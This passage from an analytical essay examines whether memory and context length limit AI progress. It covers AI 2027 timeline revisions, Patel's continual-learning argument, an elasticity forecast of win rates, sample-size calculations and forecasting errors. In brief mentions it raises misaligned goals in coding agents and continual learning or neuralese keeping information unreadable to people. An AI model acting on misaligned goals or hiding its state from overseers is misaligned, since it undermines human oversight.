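Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length of task a model can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. For coding tasks in general, *AI 2027* cites a METR estimate of one doubling every four months since 2024. If both trends held for a year, the length of task models can complete without written reasoning would double, while the length for coding tasks in general would grow eightfold, so models would depend more on written reasoning.

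The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has revised its dates several times. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

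Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI. The forecasts use measures such as coding speed, task length, revenue and research ability, but not memory size, so their dates could turn out to be right even if the memory breakthrough never happens.

### Is long-term memory the main bottleneck?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives missing memory a larger role. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he argued that language models do not get better at a job over months the way people do. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He expected that in about 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

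*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories and described huge context windows as a way to compensate. On this view, a longer window is a poor substitute for long-term memory in anything that takes months to learn.

Other forecasters point to different bottlenecks. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled that when the team began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency" (tasks with many steps). Kokotajlo believed developers mainly needed to train models for it. In the August update, Lifland allowed for a shortage of training data, and Halstead worried that poor judgment or misaligned goals could hold coding agents back. FutureSearch, whose forecasters adapted the scenario's models, expected slower progress because of research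 bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention.

The experiments on agents' notes support part of Patel's argument, since agents that kept rewriting their lessons often ended up worse off. But METR's estimate suggests that AI has sped up research even without humanlike learning. Continual learning might also raise the same safety concern as neuralese. A reader commenting on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that both preserve information in a form that people can't read, unlike written notes.

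### A forecast for a tenfold longer window

Suppose a model wins half its games against some opponent, and its developer then makes its context window ten times as long and changes nothing else. To forecast the new win rate, we need an elasticity for each of the three links from context window to outcome. The table uses odds for the last two links.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
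| Window → effective context | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | Judgment |
| Effective context → odds that a plan succeeds | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 | Middle value measured for recall, the rest judgment |
| Odds that a plan succeeds → odds of winning | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Judgment |
| All three multiplied | 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 | |
| New win rate | 50% | 53% | 83% | |

For the first link, a value of zero fits the results for breadth-first search on GraphWalks, where four leading models' scores fell below 80 before their context windows were full. A value of 1 would fit a model that stays accurate to the end of its current window and remains equally accurate over the added length. The middle value is a guess between the two.

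The middle value for the second link comes from GPT-5-mini, whose odds of correctly answering questions about old conversations rose with an elasticity of 0.35 when it received the full history. That test measured recall, so applying the figure to planning is a judgment. The high value is double the middle one. Zero is about right for planning tasks that have a known method and need little memory, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

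The third link, between a plan's success and winning, is the least certain. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the odds that a plan succeeds raises the odds of winning by about 41 percent. The exponent could be zero if the opponent adapts to the better plan, or if the contest depends on money or allies.

In the middle case, a tenfold longer window multiplies effective context by 10^0.3, or about 2. This multiplies the odds of a successful plan by 2^0.35, or about 1.27, and the odds of winning by 1.27^0.5, or about 1.13. Starting from even odds, that gives a win rate of 53 percent. If the odds of winning grew in proportion to the window, the win rate would be 91 percent, above even the high case.

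EdgeBench offers a rough check on the first two links. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 a context window five times as long, which raised its score by 4.4 to 5.8 points. For an agent that starts at 50 percent, the middle values predict a gain of about 4 points and the high values about 25. So the high values fit only tasks that depend on memory much more than EdgeBench's do. EdgeBench tests the two links only in combination, so one value could be too high and the other too low.

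The gain disappears if any one of the three links is zero, while the high case requires all three to take their high values. Suppose each link has a 20 percent chance of being zero and a 20 percent chance of taking its high value, independently of the others. The chance that at least one link is zero is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, while the chance that all three are high is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent.

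### Why one measured elasticity does not transfer

It is tempting to replace these guesses with a measured number. In the trust game that Liu and colleagues ran, the reward per round for Gemma 3 12B fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as its history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. By the usual formula,

$$e = \frac{\ln(5.19/8.59)}{\ln(80/2)} \approx -0.14$$

This elasticity describes one model in one game over one range. Between one round and two, Gemma's reward rose from 4.01 to 8.59, an elasticity of about +1.1. From 2 to 80 rounds in the same game, GPT-OSS 120B had an elasticity of −0.20, while Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 Coder 32B were close to zero. Gemma's elasticity was zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated at both lengths.

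The number also depends on how the reward is calculated. If later rounds count for slightly less than earlier ones, Gemma's elasticity is −0.09. A player can always get at least 4 points by never cooperating. If only the points above 4 count, the elasticity is −0.37.

Extending the trend soon gives absurd results. At a trend of −0.14, Gemma's reward would fall below 4 once its history reached about 540 rounds, even though the simplest strategy guarantees at least 4. Both players also had equally long histories, so the measurement can't show what one player gains by remembering more than the other.

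### How many games a test needs

Better forecasts need experiments large enough to detect the effect. Suppose stored memory really does raise an agent's win rate from 30 to 60 percent, as it appeared to do over ten games per condition in the Slay the Spire 2 study. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The number of games per condition is then

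$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.3, 0.6 and 0.45, the top of the fraction is about 3.78 and the bottom is 0.09, which gives 42 games. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, needs about 49.

With ten games per condition, Fisher's test would detect this difference only about 12 percent of the time. A significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because the smallest significant gap between two sets of ten games is five wins, or 50 percentage points.

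Detecting smaller effects takes far more games. The high case in the worked forecast, a rise from 50 to 83 percent, would take about 30 games per condition, while the middle case would take about 4,400. Using the same card deals or starting positions in both conditions could reduce these numbers, because luck would then affect the two conditions more equally.

### Four errors to avoid

Comparing newer models with older ones can make memory seem far more important than it is. Until mid-2025, the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year, while METR's estimate implies that the length of coding tasks models could complete grew eightfold. Dividing ln 8 by ln 30 gives an apparent elasticity of task length to context length of 0.61. But models kept improving after their context windows stopped growing, so much of this effect probably had other causes.

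Another error is to use the nominal window instead of effective context. In the middle case of the worked forecast, this means setting the first link to 1 instead of 0.3. The predicted win rate then rises from 53 to 60 percent, so more than two-thirds of the predicted gain would come from memory that the model can't use well.

A threshold can also look like a steady trend. Gemma needed to see two past rounds before it cooperated much in the trust game, which is why the elasticity between one round and two was so high. Applying that elasticity up to 80 rounds would predict a reward of almost 500 points per round, when the most a player can get is 20. The hangman agents crossed a similar threshold with fewer than 100 tokens of private notes, and that improvement is no reason to expect further gains from 100,000 tokens.

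Finally, a forecast has to include the opponent's gains. If the opponent's window also grows tenfold and helps it equally, the win rate stays at 50 percent even in the high case. If the opponent's window grows only fivefold, the model's relative advantage is a factor of two, and the middle case gives a win rate of about 51 percent.
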